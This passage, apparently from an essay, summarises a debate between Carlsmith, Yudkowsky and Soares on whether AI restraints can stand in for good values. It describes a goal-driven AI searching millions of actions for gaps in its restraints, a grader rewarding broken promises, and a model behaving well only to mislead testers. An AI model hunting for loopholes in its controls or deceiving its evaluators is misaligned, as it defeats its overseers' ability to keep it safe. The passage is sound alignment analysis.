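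Developers will also want AIs to pursue ambitious goals, such as making a lot of money over ten years. An AI that wants to reach such a goal has a reason to look for actions its restraints don't cover. Suppose one in every million possible actions is dangerous but wrongly permitted by the restraints. An AI that takes 1,000 ordinary actions has about a 0.1% chance of stumbling on one. An AI that searches ten million actions for a way around its restraints will almost certainly find one. The restraints therefore have to be nearly as exact as the values they replaced.

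Carlsmith treats this as a real problem. He also thinks it is hard to decide how strong the restraints should be, since an AI will override weak ones and become too timid to be useful under strong ones. His answer is partly to limit what the AI can do, so that it can find few ways around the restraints. He is mainly concerned with AIs of intermediate ability that could help with alignment research, and he thinks it might be enough for these to follow instructions about as reliably as current chatbots do.

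As Carlsmith acknowledges, the comparison with cats assumes accurate training data and a model that isn't behaving well just to mislead its testers. The first assumption doesn't hold for the o3 snapshots. A grader that rewards broken promises is like a set of photographs with some of the dogs labelled as cats, and a model trained on those photographs would learn the wrong labels along with the right ones.

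Yudkowsky and Soares also reply that current AIs rarely meet situations radically unlike their training, while a superintelligence would meet them constantly because it would have so many more options. Carlsmith thinks developers may be able to avoid such a large jump. They could make big increases in an AI's abilities only while it has no dangerous options, then train and test it at its new level before giving it any. Yudkowsky also says he no longer relies heavily on the old argument about values that are almost right. He thinks current methods are too crude to come that close, and that what an AI wanted most would be far from anything its training suggested.

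Soares and Carlsmith differ less in their practical advice than this disagreement suggests. Soares doesn't want the first very capable AI to pursue all of human values either. He would give it simple, limited goals aimed at ending the period of greatest danger, and leave the rest of the future to a more reliable process. Carlsmith calls it extremely dangerous to rely on strange motives in AIs smarter than people, and wants earlier AIs to help find a way to avoid doing so.
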